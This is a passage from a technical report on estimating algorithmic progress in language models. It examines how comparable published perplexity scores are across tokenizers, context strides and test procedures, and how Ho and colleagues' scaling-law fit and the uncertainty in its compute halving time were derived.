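But Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, though they thought it more likely that the RHN had received more tuning in its original paper. On the enwik8 dataset, where models predict single characters, their retuned LSTM and RHN tied at 1.30 bits per character, worse than the RHN's published 1.27. These models trained for only 14 passes through the text, about a tenth as many as the original RHN, and retuning did not make up for the shorter training.

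So part of the fall in record perplexity came from better tuning. Tuning counts as algorithmic progress under the definition used here because it lets the final training run reach a given loss with less compute. But in a trend drawn through published scores, the gain appears in the year someone found the settings, and it is often attributed to whichever new design came with them. The trend also leaves out the compute used to search for the settings, which in this case took over a thousand training runs.

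### Can these scores give a rate in compute?

Estimating a rate of algorithmic progress from this record requires knowing how much compute each score took. The papers by Bengio, Mikolov, Zaremba, Jozefowicz and their colleagues report training times on particular hardware, but not total FLOP.

Training time is a poor substitute. Mikolov and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the Brown corpus in about 6 hours. They compared this with Bengio's reported times for a network of similar size on similar data: 113 days for a basic implementation and 26 hours with a faster training method. The longest time is about 450 times the shortest, but the difference reflects better code and, probably, faster computers as well as better methods.

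Some papers give enough detail to estimate the training compute. Bengio's Associated Press network had about 11.9 million parameters and made five passes through 14 million words, so the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives about 5 × 10^15 FLOP. Training took around three weeks on 40 processors. If these were the 1.2 GHz machines the paper describes, they ran for about 9 × 10^16 clock cycles in total. Assuming one operation per cycle would therefore overestimate the compute about 17-fold.

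Zaremba and colleagues give layer sizes, vocabulary size and the number of passes through PTB, which is enough to apply the same rule to each of their models. The rule slightly overstates the compute here because a network looks up its input vectors without multiplying by them.

| Model | Parameters | Passes | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one GPU | PTB perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout, 200 units | 4.7 million | 13 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 2–3 hours | 114.5 |
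| Ten of these, averaged | 47 million | 13 each | 3.4 × 10^15 | 20–30 hours | 80.0 |
| Dropout, 650 units | 20 million | 39 | 4.3 × 10^15 | half a day | 82.7 |
| Dropout, 1,500 units | 66 million | 55 | 2.0 × 10^16 | one day | 78.4 |

The best single model used about 60 times as much compute as the one without dropout, so a reader comparing only their perplexities could easily credit the whole difference to better methods.

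How much compute dropout saved depends on whether the comparison allows averaging several models without it. A single LSTM without dropout could not have reached a perplexity of 78.4 at any budget, since making it larger made it worse, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. But ten small LSTMs without dropout, averaged, scored better than the medium-sized LSTM with dropout and needed slightly fewer operations, so by that comparison dropout saved no training compute. The ten small LSTMs took more GPU time, however, because small networks make poor use of a GPU. PTB is poorly suited to measuring compute savings because the shortage of text limited these models more than the shortage of compute did.

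The step from 78.4 to the retuned LSTM's 58.3 is no easier to convert into a compute saving. The retuned model had 24 million parameters. Melis and colleagues give the same figure for the large LSTM of 2014, but its layer sizes and vocabulary imply the 66 million in the table. Each pass through the text therefore took a little over a third as much compute with the retuned model. Its training run used less compute in total if it made fewer than about 150 passes, but the paper doesn't give the number for PTB, and the tuning runs would add to the total.

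The simple rule overestimates the training computation for the large 1BW models because it counts every output-layer parameter at every token. In the best LSTM of Jozefowicz and colleagues, about 820 million of the 1.04 billion parameters were in the output layer, which has a set of parameters for each of 793,471 words. To save time, they compared the correct word at each training step with a random sample of 8,192 others, which cut the computation in that layer about 100-fold.

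Their paper directly measures one reduction in training time. They trained the same LSTM with two versions of this sampling trick. Noise contrastive estimation treats each sampled word as a separate yes-or-no question, while importance sampling makes a single choice among all of them. With importance sampling, the model reached a perplexity of 45 in 8 hours. With noise contrastive estimation, it was still at 46.1 after 34 hours on the same hardware, so importance sampling was more than four times as fast. Few papers of the period report a comparison with the model, data and hardware all held fixed.

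Ho and colleagues made up for the missing figures by inferring compute from the number of parameters and the size of the training set. They collected more than 400 models, but only about 231 came with a perplexity, a publication date, a parameter count and a training set size. Their main formula leaves out the number of passes through the training set, so it does not distinguish 13 passes through PTB from 55. They report that their core results stayed broadly the same when they accounted for repeated passes.

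## When two perplexities can be compared

A lower perplexity shows that one model predicts better than another only if researchers scored both on the same text, counted the same units, gave both the same amount of preceding text and followed the same test procedure. Published scores often differ in at least one of these respects, which can change the perplexity even when the model is the same. Testing habits changed over the same years as the models, so these differences can distort a historical trend.

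### The same text

Scores on different test sets are not comparable, and even small changes to a single text can affect the score. Putting the text in lower case makes the test easier because the model no longer has to predict capitalization. A change that software can reverse exactly removes no information. *Megatron-LM* (2019), which describes a transformer with 8.3 billion parameters, uses reversible changes to clean up odd punctuation and spacing in WT103 before the test. It still divides the loss by the original number of words, so its score can be compared with older ones.

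Testers also choose whether to score documents one at a time or join several into a single input. *Paloma* (2023) scores them separately because a model given several documents together can use information from one to predict the text of the next.

### Words, tokens and bytes

Suppose a passage has 100 words and takes up 600 bytes of computer storage. An unaccented English letter or a space takes up one byte. Suppose also that a model's total loss on the passage, summed over its tokens, is 400 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The table divides this total in four ways.

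| Unit | Number in the passage | Loss per unit | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 100 | 4.00 nats | Perplexity 54.6 |
| Token, first tokenizer | 130 | 3.08 nats | Perplexity 21.7 |
| Token, second tokenizer | 160 | 2.50 nats | Perplexity 12.2 |
| Byte | 600 | 0.67 nats | 0.96 bits per byte |

Every row describes an equally good prediction, since the passage received the same probability each time. Only the divisor differs. With *T* tokens, *W* words and *B* bytes in the text, the conversions are

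perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(*T*/*W*)

bits per byte = (loss per token × *T*) / (*B* × ln 2)

For the first tokenizer, 21.7^1.3 gives 54.6, and 400 / (600 × 0.693) gives 0.96. The second tokenizer gives the same results. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) derives equivalent formulas but warns that converting to words reduces the tokenizer's influence without eliminating it.

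The WikiText-103 test set has 245,566 words, which the tokenizer in *Megatron-LM* splits into 270,329 tokens, about 10% more. A model with a perplexity of 20 per word would have a perplexity of 15.2 per token. Forgetting to convert from tokens to words would make the score 24% lower, as much as two and a half years of algorithmic progress at the 10% a year that Ho and colleagues estimate. For example, Skeptric's blog post *Measuring a Language Model* points out that Hugging Face's documentation gives a WikiText-2 score averaged over GPT-2's tokens instead of words.

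The change of unit may also explain a result that Ho and colleagues rely on. They cite *Language Models with Transformers* (Wang, Li and Smola, 2019) for the finding that switching from words to sub-word tokens can cut perplexity by about 30% with the same architecture. Wang and colleagues replaced an LSTM's word vocabulary with the 30,000 word pieces used by BERT, a Google transformer, and the average perplexity on PTB and WikiText-2 fell from about 58 to about 40. But they don't describe converting the result back to perplexity per word. If the new vocabulary split the text into just 10% more units, the change of unit alone would produce the whole fall, without the LSTM predicting the text any better.

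### Where the conversion breaks down

The formulas work only if both models assign a probability to the same string. A model with a closed vocabulary predicts an altered string, in which an easily predicted marker replaces every word outside a fixed list. This makes the text easier to predict, and rescaling the score can't correct for that. In the extreme case, a model with an empty list would replace every word with the marker and reach a perfect perplexity of 1. PTB scores are comparable with each other as long as the models use the same 10,000 words, but not with the score of a model that predicts the original newspaper text.

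A user of SRILM, a toolkit for building language models, described a similar problem in the mailing-list thread *How to compare LMs training with different vocabularies?* Two models had perplexities of 416 and 190 on the same test set, yet the second made more errors in speech recognition. Their total losses differed by only 1.4%. The vocabularies split the text into words differently, and the figures imply that the second perplexity is averaged across 13% more units. The reply called it "hard or impossible" to compare models with different vocabularies, even when both split the text into words the same way.

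Another difficulty is that sub-word tokenizers can often split a string in several ways, such as "union-izable" and "un-ion-izable". The string's probability is the sum over all possible splits, but researchers normally count only the tokenizer's default one, which makes the loss slightly too high. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, estimated the missing part by trying 128 splits of each document. Including the other splits lowered the perplexity of a transformer trained on English news from 22.62 to 22.56 on held-out news, and by up to 1.9% on scientific abstracts, which were unlike its training text. Effects of this size hardly matter when measuring a decade of progress.

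### Is bits per byte neutral?

Bits per byte has become a common way to compare models with different tokenizers. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports it on 18,523 documents, including books, web pages, code and WT103. An average over such a mixture can hide opposite results on different kinds of text. The open model project Marin therefore compares two models on one slice of data at a time. Its software assigns each token's loss to the bytes it covers (Marin, *Perplexity gap analysis*).

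Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer. They considered models that give every token the same probability, roughly as a network does before training. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, the loss per token is ln *V*. A larger vocabulary raises this loss but reduces the number of tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, a standard tokenizer gave the lowest bits per byte when its vocabulary had about 24,000 tokens. Two such models, neither of which had learned anything, differed by 0.88 bits per byte because they used different published tokenizers, each with 200,000 tokens.

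The difference arises because developers build the vocabulary from strings that are common in real text. Even tokens chosen at random produce plausible fragments of English, so some of the learning happens in the tokenizer. If a tokenizer instead cuts text into blocks of equal length, the untrained model scores 8 bits per byte whatever the block length.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that, whenever untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions, no measure can do all of the following:

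- give the best expected score only to the true probabilities of the text;
- give equal scores to any two systems that assign every text the same probability;
- give equal scores to untrained models with different tokenizers.

Loss per token fails the second and third requirements, and bits per byte fails only the third. Failing the third seems acceptable for measuring algorithmic progress, because the tokenizer is part of the training method, and a tokenizer that lets developers reach the same bits per byte with less compute is a real improvement. Loss per token can also fall simply because the same total loss is divided by more tokens, which does not reduce the compute needed.

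It is less certain that lower bits per byte means a more capable model. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, which another researcher had trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and test scores ranged from −0.30 on mathematics problems to +0.02 on grammar, where −1 would mean that lower bits per byte always came with a higher score. One reason is that bits per byte measures how well a model predicts the whole correct answer, including its format and wording, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. But the scores of these 85 models varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as scores from repeated runs of the same model would. The weak correlation is therefore little evidence about models whose training compute differs by a factor of hundreds.

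Schaeffer and Koyejo also checked an alternative measure, which subtracts the loss of a simple model that predicts tokens only from their frequency. Its supporters had reported a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character, but the correlation fell to 0.057 after Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the differences between model sizes. Large models had done well on both measures, which hid that the measures ranked vocabularies differently.

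### Context length and stride

Unlike a recurrent network, a standard transformer sees only a window of fixed length. The quickest way to test a transformer is to cut the text into windows that don't overlap. The first tokens in each window then have almost no context, which makes them hard to predict.

A sliding window reduces this problem. With a window of 1,024 tokens and a stride of 256, the tester scores the whole first window, then repeatedly moves the window forward by 256 tokens and scores only the 256 new ones. Each new token has at least 768 tokens of context. A smaller stride guarantees more context but takes more computation, because the model processes each token more times.

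In *Shortformer*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2020) trained one transformer design with several window lengths. They scored each model on the WikiText-103 validation set twice, once with non-overlapping windows and once with a sliding window that moved one token at a time.

| Window length (tokens) | Perplexity, separate windows | Perplexity, sliding window | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 | 17% |
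| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 | 8% |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 | 6% |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 | 4% |

With separate windows, lengthening the window from 128 to 3,072 tokens appears to lower perplexity by 22%. With a sliding window, the reduction is only 9%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from having fewer tokens near the start of a window. The most thorough test, a stride of 1, is not always necessary. For the longest window, a stride of 512 gave the same perplexity and ran 500 times faster.

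*The Pile* (2021) compares GPT-2 and GPT-3 using separate windows of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3. The models share a tokenizer, so the units match, but GPT-3 has more context and fewer tokens at the start of windows, where prediction is hard. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that a longer window leaves fewer tokens with little context, so the choice of stride should matter less for recent models. Stride can still distort a comparison between a short window and a long one. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) criticises earlier tests for cutting off text that did not fit in the window, and recommends a stride of a quarter of the window's length.

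### Updating the model during the test

In dynamic evaluation, the model keeps learning from the test text after predicting it. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* scores five words at a time, then changes the parameters *θ* by a rule whose basic form is

*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) − *η* × *g* + *λ* × (*θ*(trained) − *θ*(old))

Here *g* is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on those five words rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. The last term pulls the parameters back towards their values at the end of training, so the influence of older text fades.

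The table shows the effect on test perplexity. The LSTM results come from that paper, and the last row comes from *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019).

| Model | Test set | Fixed parameters | Dynamic evaluation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | PTB | 85.6 | 71.7 | 16% |
| AWD-LSTM | PTB | 57.7 | 51.1 | 11% |
| Standard LSTM | WikiText-2 | 103.4 | 59.8 | 42% |
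| AWD-LSTM | WikiText-2 | 66.1 | 44.3 | 33% |
| Transformer-XL | WT103 | 18.1 | 16.4 | 9% |

The weaker LSTM gained more on both PTB and WikiText-2. Krause and colleagues take the smaller gain for Transformer-XL as a sign that transformers already make better use of repetition in the text.

*Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) argues that dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps learning during the test, is fairer for comparing language models with compression programs, which have no separate training and test data. The method is less suitable for measuring savings in training compute, because the learning done during the test doesn't count towards the training total. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) leaves dynamic evaluation scores out of its main WikiText-103 comparison.

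### How Ho and colleagues handled these differences

Ho and colleagues tried to collect scores from roughly comparable tests, but many papers gave too little detail for them to check this. They excluded models that used a cache of recent words. Their list of exclusions does not mention dynamic evaluation, and they expect adaptation during the test to act mostly as noise.

To check the effect of tokenization, "Algorithmic progress in language models" adds a term to its formula that depends on the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The estimated halving time moved from 8.4 to 8.0 months, and its 95% confidence interval from 4.5–14.3 to 4.0–17.1 months. The paper suggests that the change was small because most models tested on the same benchmark used similar vocabularies. This also limits the check, because if few models differ in vocabulary, and those that do are mostly recent, the formula can't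 easily separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of time. Converting between per-token and per-word perplexity also requires the number of tokens per word, and vocabulary size is only a rough guide to that number.

The estimate for context length is only a rough calculation from published relations between context and loss. The yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. The halving time was not recalculated. If the measured progress included all of this effect, and removing it slowed the rate proportionally, the halving time would rise to between 9 and 21 months. Removing all of it would go too far, because a design that makes long contexts practical and uses them well is an algorithmic improvement. Only the part that comes from giving old designs an easier test should be removed.

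They also put the effect of sub-word tokens at about 30%, and the effects of preprocessing and stride at about 10% each. They respond to the worry about inconsistent tests by arguing that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, more than yearly changes in testing could plausibly explain.

The reply makes a convincing case that changes in testing did not produce the whole trend. A 10% annual fall in perplexity from 2012 to 2023 compounds to 69%. If every late score benefited from both sub-word tokens and better preprocessing, and every early score from neither, the two together would lower perplexity by 37%. That is equivalent to about 4.4 of the 11 years, so most of the improvement would remain, but the halving time would lengthen from 8.4 to about 14 months.

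That case is deliberately extreme. *Megatron-LM*, for example, converted its score to perplexity per word, and testers often used larger strides for larger models, which raises perplexity and hides some progress. A smaller bias is quite possible, and the confidence interval does not account for it. Ho and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the same scores, so a bias shared by most of the recent scores would carry into every sample.

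## How a rate is drawn from a scatter of models

The most direct way to turn perplexity scores into a rate is to pick one model and look for later models that reached the same loss with less compute. When Ho and colleagues tried this, the compute required halved every 14.9 months with Megatron-LM as the reference and every 5.9 months with GPT-2. The estimate depends heavily on the reference model, and few later models both closely match its loss and have a known training compute.

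For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues instead fitted one formula to all the models. The formula predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and publication date, and they calculated the rate of progress from the terms that depend on the date. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had fitted a similar formula with date terms to image-recognition models. It started from a dataset of 124 models and used at most three from each paper. Ho and colleagues adapted this method to text by replacing image accuracy with loss and the compute term with one for the number of parameters.

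### The Chinchilla formula

The starting point is the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues' work on Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Loss per token |
| E | Irreducible loss |
| N | Number of parameters |
| D | Number of training tokens |
| A, B | Constants that set the size of the two reducible parts |
| α, β | Exponents that set how quickly those parts shrink |

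A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. If α is 0.3, doubling the number of parameters multiplies A/N^α by 2^−0.3, or 0.81. The doubling doesn't change B/D^β, so a developer who keeps enlarging a model without adding text gains less and less.

A formula based on total compute alone would miss this. It would give the same loss to a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens as to a model with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, because 6 × N × D is the same for both. Among real models, the ratio of parameters to tokens in the dataset spans more than five orders of magnitude. When Ho and colleagues tried a compute-only formula, it gave halving times of roughly one to five months, which they considered implausible.

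### Adding the publication date

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes a single method, so it has no place for algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues add progress by treating better methods as if they were extra parameters and extra text. For a model published at date Y, in years, they define

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y0))

Here Y0 is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are constant growth rates. Putting N_eff and D_eff in place of N and D gives

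L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y0)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y0))

where α_year = α × g_N and β_year = β × g_D. The exponents α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. α_year and β_year describe how it falls over time when neither grows.

Effective parameters double after a time T_N for which e^(g_N × T_N) = 2. Since g_N = α_year/α, and the same reasoning applies to data,

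T_N = (α/α_year) × ln 2

T_D = (β/β_year) × ln 2

Compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. A doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate, which means that

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Suppose a fit gave the invented values α = 0.07, α_year = 0.0243, β = 0.04 and β_year = 0.0256. Then T_N is 2.0 years, or 24 months, and T_D is 1.08 years, or 13 months. Adding 1/24 and 1/13 gives 0.1186, and T_C is the reciprocal of that sum, 8.4 months.

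For example, training a model with 100 million parameters on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP. After 8.4 months, a developer could reach the same loss with about 78 million parameters and 640 million tokens, which takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP.

That developer might do even better by dividing the smaller budget differently between parameters and text. To see whether this matters, Ho and colleagues calculated how long algorithmic progress takes to lower the loss by as much as doubling compute does when the developer divides it in the best way. They got 8.6 months, compared with 8.4 months from the simple formula.

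The table shows the values they actually estimated.

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| α_year | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| β | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |
| β_year | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

The intervals for both date coefficients include zero, so the data cannot show that developers got better at using parameters or at using text, taken separately. The combined rate is much more certain, because resamples of the data that gave a low value for one coefficient tended to give a high value for the other. The central estimates imply that effective parameters doubled only about every 12 years and effective data about every 9 months, but this split is too uncertain to mean much.

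### The models in the dataset

Ho and colleagues gathered their roughly 400 models from about 200 papers, along with the 25 models they tested themselves. They report that about 231 had all the information needed for the formula, although an appendix to their paper gives 370. Where a paper left out the number of parameters, they sometimes calculated it from the layer sizes or copied it from a known model with the same design.

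If a paper presented several models, the researchers kept those that differed greatly in size, used clearly different algorithms or had scores on another test set. From papers with ten or more models, they favoured the ones with the lowest perplexity, which skews the dataset towards each team's best results. They left out models that look up passages in a stored text collection, were compressed after training or learned from another model's output. Such techniques can change the best balance between parameters and data, so the same formula may not describe these models.

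The main fit uses at most three models per paper, a limit that removed about 50 models. Before the limit, the paper on OPT, a family of transformers, supplied 14. Models from one paper usually share training text and test procedures, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Counting them as independent evidence would make the confidence interval too narrow. As a check, Ho and colleagues also fitted all the models together while estimating how strongly errors within a paper were correlated. They found a correlation of about 0.45 and a halving time of 8.1 months.

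D counts each token in the training set once, even if the model trained on it several times. The researchers also tried counting every pass, and giving later passes less weight because a model learns less from repeated text. With these alternatives, the central estimate of the halving time ranged from 3.5 to 9.2 months, depending partly on how they handled papers that don't report the number of passes.

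The dataset includes few models from before 2017. About 80% of the models whose training compute is known used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, so the fit provides little information about the largest models of 2023.

### Choosing among 90 candidates

The formula leaves several choices open, such as whether PTB and WikiText share the constants A and B, and whether they share a rate of progress. Ho and colleagues wrote 15 versions, which they call models 1 to 15. This report calls them "specifications" to avoid confusion with language models. Ho and colleagues fitted each specification with six strengths of regularization, here a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, which produced 90 candidates.

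They compared the candidate formulas by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each language model, they removed it from the data, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the removed model's loss and squared the error. They then averaged the squared errors. A formula with too many coefficients overfits and predicts the removed models badly.

Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and published a revised version at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. The table gives the lowest error for selected specifications in both versions. Specifications 16 and 17 are extra comparisons that include no algorithmic progress.

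| Specification | What it allows | Error, original | Error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | One rate of progress, separate constants for each test set | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| 10 | Separate rates and constants for each test set | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| 13 | As 7, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| 14 | Progress only through changing exponents | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| 15 | As 7, with changing exponents as well | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |
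| 16 | No progress | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |
| 17 | No progress, separate exponents for transformers | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |

In the original version, specification 10 had the lowest error, but specification 7's was almost the same. Ho and colleagues chose specification 7 because it has fewer coefficients and gives a single rate of progress instead of one for each test set. It explained about 91% of the variation in loss among the removed models.

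With a mean squared error of 0.0486, a typical prediction misses the loss by about 0.22, or the perplexity by about 25%. Two years of algorithmic progress make about as much difference, so the rate of progress can only be estimated by averaging over many models.

The case for specification 7 is weaker in the revised version. Specification 10 now predicts noticeably better, and specification 7 ranks eleventh of the 15. The text still includes the claim that specification 7 outperforms specifications 13 to 15, which is now true only of 14. The ranking is fragile, though, because changing only the penalty strength moves the error of specification 10 from 0.0422 to 0.0480. Specification 7 is a reasonable choice for anyone who wants one overall rate, more for its simplicity than its accuracy.

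### Why irreducible loss is zero

Most specifications, including specification 7, set E to zero, although no real model could reach a loss of zero. Ho and colleagues did this because they could not estimate a plausible value from their data, and because including E hardly changed the result. With E included, the halving time was 8.8 months.

This check is less reassuring than it looks, because the two formulas being compared were nearly the same. When they fitted E, it came out at almost exactly zero for WikiText-103 and about 0.1 for PTB. Fixing E at a realistic value, well above zero, would have been a stronger test. They warn against using their coefficients to decide how to divide a training budget.

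### A constant rate

The formula has one growth rate for the whole period. If progress came in bursts, the fitted rate would be an average that might not describe any particular year.

Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had sped up by allowing different rates before and after a chosen year, with cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017. They do not see this as strong evidence of a speed-up and acknowledge that the test could easily miss a moderate one. MIT CSAIL quotes Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the work, as favouring a roughly constant rate. On this view, algorithms account for a shrinking share of the gains only because compute has grown so much.

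### One law for recurrent networks and transformers

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to transformers similar to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues also applied it to LSTMs and other recurrent networks, arguing that these follow scaling laws too. But Gundlach and colleagues found evidence in their own training runs that LSTMs and transformers have different scaling exponents.

Specification 13 tests this by giving transformers their own α and β. It predicted slightly worse than specification 7 on the original data but better on the revised data. Even without date terms, separate exponents for transformers lowered the error on the revised data from 0.0629 to 0.0567. The revised data therefore tend to support separate scaling laws for transformers and other models.

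Ho and colleagues also fitted only the non-transformer models. The central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, close to the main result, but the confidence interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that methods were getting worse, so this fit does not show whether they improved.

### Progress that multiplies resources

In this formula, an improvement that doubles effective data doubles it at every dataset size. An improvement that raised the exponent β would instead help more as datasets grew. Suppose a new method raised β from 0.04 to 0.05 and did as well as the old method on the smallest dataset. With 100 times as much text, the new method would match the old method with 316 times as much, a 3.2-fold gain in effective data. With 10,000 times as much text, the gain would be 10-fold.

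Specifications 14 and 15 let the exponents drift over time. In the original version, a model with only drifting exponents predicted no better than one that assumed no progress, and adding drifting exponents to specification 7 did not help. Ho and colleagues concluded that this kind of progress was negligible.

The revised figures are less clear. With no penalty on the coefficients, specification 14 closes about 70% of the gap between no progress and specification 7. With even the weakest penalty, its error rises from 0.0514 to 0.0639 and the advantage disappears. The form of the drift term may explain this, and may have made the test poorly suited to finding the effect. The term multiplies a coefficient by the logarithm of the year. If that is the calendar year, the logarithm rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so any noticeable drift would need a large coefficient, which the penalty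 discourages.

### Publication date as a stand-in for method

The only information the formula uses about a model's method is the model's publication date. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that, taken literally, this means Anthropic could not have had better algorithms than xAI in 2025, nor could xAI have had better ones than academic researchers.

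Such differences would do little harm if they were unrelated to the size of the training run. But developers see how well their methods work in small experiments before they decide how much compute and data to use. This can bias the estimate in either direction:

- If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, the fit attributes some of the benefit of the methods to the text. β comes out too high, and progress looks too slow.
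- If better methods allow a developer to stay ahead with less text, β comes out too low, and progress looks too fast.

Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between method quality and dataset size lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. The exact figures depend on how much methods differ within a year, which Whitfill had to assume.

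Some evidence suggests that the real estimate is too fast. Experiments that keep the method fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. T_D is proportional to β, so using 0.37 and leaving β_year unchanged would make the estimated progress in data use about nine times slower. Whitfill presents this only as a first-pass argument and notes that the two values could differ for many other reasons.

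One likely reason is the irreducible loss. The experiments estimate it separately, so their β describes only the part of the loss that more text can remove. With E set to zero, the same term must also cover the irreducible part, which a smaller exponent fits better. β_year would shrink for the same reason, so the ratio of the two, which sets the rate, could be much less distorted than a ninefold gap suggests. Kaplan and colleagues, who also fitted the whole loss with a power law, found a similarly small exponent of 0.048 for compute. Another explanation, from Ho and colleagues, is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann have similar slopes, so the data provide little basis for choosing between them.

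None of their checks resolves Whitfill's objection. The comparison with specification 16 shows that including the date clearly improves the predictions, but it would do so even if the estimated rate were biased. They acknowledge the related difficulty that developers often introduced better methods and larger training runs at the same time. Whitfill suggests running experiments that vary the method and the compute independently, or finding cases where something unrelated to a developer's methods changed how much compute the developer could use.

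## What "halved every eight months" means and how uncertain it is

Using specification 7, Ho and colleagues estimated that the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The first version of their paper, from March 2024, rounds this to about eight months. Perplexity falls much more slowly. At 10% a year, it drops by about 7% in the time the required compute takes to halve.

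They reported two other estimates. Pooling the results of the ten candidate formulas that predicted best gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The numerical procedure, which assumes the best division of compute between parameters and text, gave 8.6 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.5 months.

### From months to factors

If the required compute halves every T months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year and 2^(108/T) over nine years. At 8.4 months, nine years contain 12.86 halvings, so the required compute falls by a factor of 2^12.86, or about 7,400.

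| Halving time (months) | Where it comes from | Saving in one year | Saving over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Ten best formulas, fast end | 256-fold | 5 × 10^21-fold |
| 4.5 | Preferred formula, fast end | 6.3-fold | 17 million-fold |
| 7.8 | Ten best formulas, central estimate | 2.9-fold | 15,000-fold |
| 8.4 | Preferred formula, central estimate | 2.7-fold | 7,400-fold |
| 8.6 | Numerical procedure, central estimate | 2.6-fold | 6,000-fold |
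| 14.3 | Preferred formula, slow end | 1.8-fold | 190-fold |
| 17.6 | Ten best formulas, slow end | 1.6-fold | 70-fold |

The two ends of the preferred formula's interval imply yearly savings that are not very far apart. But the difference compounds, so after nine years the total savings differ by a factor of about 90,000.

The fast end of the pooled interval is impossible. A 5 × 10^21-fold saving would shrink a training run of 10^25 FLOP to about 2,000 operations, too few for any useful language model to make a single prediction. Ho and colleagues say in the later version of their paper that there is reason to be sceptical of the fast ends and that they report them for transparency. The slow ends are more informative because they are not obviously impossible.

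### What the interval covers

Ho and colleagues used bootstrapping to get the interval for the preferred formula. They drew models at random from their dataset, allowing repeats, and fitted the formula to each sample. They did this 100 times and left out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. Each end of the interval therefore depends on only two or three fits, so it is approximate.

The interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months shows how much the estimate could change if the dataset contained a somewhat different set of models. It does not mean that the halving time varied between those values from year to year. The interval is also calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct. The pooled estimate allows for some doubt about the formula, which is one reason its interval is wider.

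Neither interval accounts for bias that affects most of the data, such as bias from more favourable testing methods or from the selection effect that Whitfill describes. Adding data from more models of the same kind would narrow the intervals without removing the bias.

### What changed in the NeurIPS version

The abstract of the version that Ho and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2024 still gives a halving time of about eight months, but with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. This estimate is the pooled result, whereas the one in the first abstract came from the preferred formula. The preferred formula's own estimate fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months between the two versions.

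| Estimate | March 2024 (95% interval) | NeurIPS (95% interval) | NeurIPS (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Pooled formulas | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Numerical procedure | 8.6 (4.5 to 14.5) | Not reported | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |

Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and also changed which candidates they pooled. The first version pooled the ten best of the 90 candidates, so the same specification could appear several times with different penalty strengths. The second version includes each specification once, with the penalty strength that predicts best. It therefore includes specifications that predicted less well, and the estimates from these vary more.

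The NeurIPS paper contains two errors. The range of 1.7 to 22.5 months is labelled a 95% interval in the main text, but the abstract correctly gives it as a 90% interval, since the 95% interval in an appendix is wider. The legend of one chart also swaps the medians, which should be 6.1 months for the preferred formula and 7.5 months for the pooled result.

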